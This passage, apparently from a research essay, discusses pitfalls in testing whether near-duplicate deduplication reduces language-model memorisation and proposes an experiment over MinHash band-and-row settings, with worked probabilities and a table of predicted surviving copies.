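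Another error is to count near-copies as unseen text. Cooper and colleagues treat a passage as unseen only if no passage in the training data lies within a chosen distance of it. They criticise Liu and colleagues' work on deleted passages because it does not account for near-duplicates that remained in the training data.

The same problem can affect controls. To test *The Hunger Games*, Cooper and colleagues used a later novel from the series, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as the control. It quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which a model has very likely trained on. The researchers removed the quotations because the highest-scoring control passage set the cut-off, and leaving them in would have raised it and hidden some memorisation of *The Hunger Games*. They point out that such contamination only makes claims of memorisation more cautious. In a test of deduplication, however, underestimating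 memorisation makes the setting look safer than it is.

Unequal training can bias the comparison in either direction. Extra passes over a smaller corpus can hide a real benefit of deduplication, as probably happened with Pythia. But if a setting removes 20% of a corpus and each model makes one pass, the deduplicated model gets 20% less training, which may reduce its copying regardless of which text was removed. Replacing the deleted text with new documents avoids both problems if those documents don't repeat anything already in the corpus.

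### An experiment on bands and rows

The missing experiment would start from one corpus with exact duplicates removed and passages planted at known similarities. Researchers would run the tool over a grid of values of b and r, with and without a verification step. They would then replace the deleted text and train identical models for one pass over the same number of tokens. The baseline would be a model trained after exact-match removal alone.

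Tests that train models on the deduplicated corpus would need several random seeds for the hash functions as well as for training. Changing only the training seed would leave the same documents in the corpus each time, so it would not show how much the result depends on which copies the tool happened to miss.

One cell of the grid might have 14 bands of eight rows and no verification. Suppose ten planted pages share 700 shingles, which include the marked passage, and each page has another 150 of its own. Any two pages then share 700 of their 1,000 distinct shingles, so s = 0.7. Suppose also that the tool deletes every page that shares a band with an earlier one, as PUFFER does within a batch.

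The tool keeps the first page. The second matches it in a given band with probability 0.7⁸, or 0.0576, and in none of the 14 bands with probability 0.44. The third page can match either earlier page, or both. All three pages agree in a given band with probability (700/1,150)⁸, or 0.0188, so the third matches at least one earlier page in that band with probability 0.0576 + 0.0576 − 0.0188, or about 0.096. It has no match in any of the 14 bands with probability 0.24. For the tenth page, that probability falls to 0.055. Summed over all ten pages, the probabilities of being kept give an average of 2.3 pages kept. If the tool compared each page only with the first, it would keep an average of 4.9.

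The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

| Setting | Average survivors from ten copies at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 14 bands of 8 rows | 2.3 |
| 450 bands of 20 rows | 3.5 |
| 9 bands of 13 rows | 7.7 |
| 20 bands of 20 rows | 9.4 |
| Exact-match removal only | 10 |

These predictions assume that the hash functions behave as if random and independent, that the tool compares all ten pages in one run, and that no other page contains any of their text. A tool that forms clusters and keeps one page from each would leave the same number of pages or fewer. Adding a verification step that requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 would reject every match, so all ten copies would survive at every setting in the table.

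Ten copies may be too few to produce a measurable difference in memorisation, since even 16 copies of a book passage had a barely detectable effect on the smaller model that Wei and colleagues trained. If the researchers planted 256 pages of the same kind, at least about nine would survive with 14 bands of eight rows, and at least about 120 with nine bands of 13 rows. That gap should be large enough to produce a measurable difference even in a small model.

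A small model would still understate the risk to a larger one. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, a 14-billion-parameter model memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that a half-billion-parameter model had memorised, along with many others. Researchers could train fewer models by running the tool at every setting and training only where the numbers of surviving copies clearly differ.

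The experiment could also show whether later developers need to train models to test a new setting. If passages with the same number of surviving copies were equally memorised at every setting, developers could judge a new setting by counting the copies it leaves.
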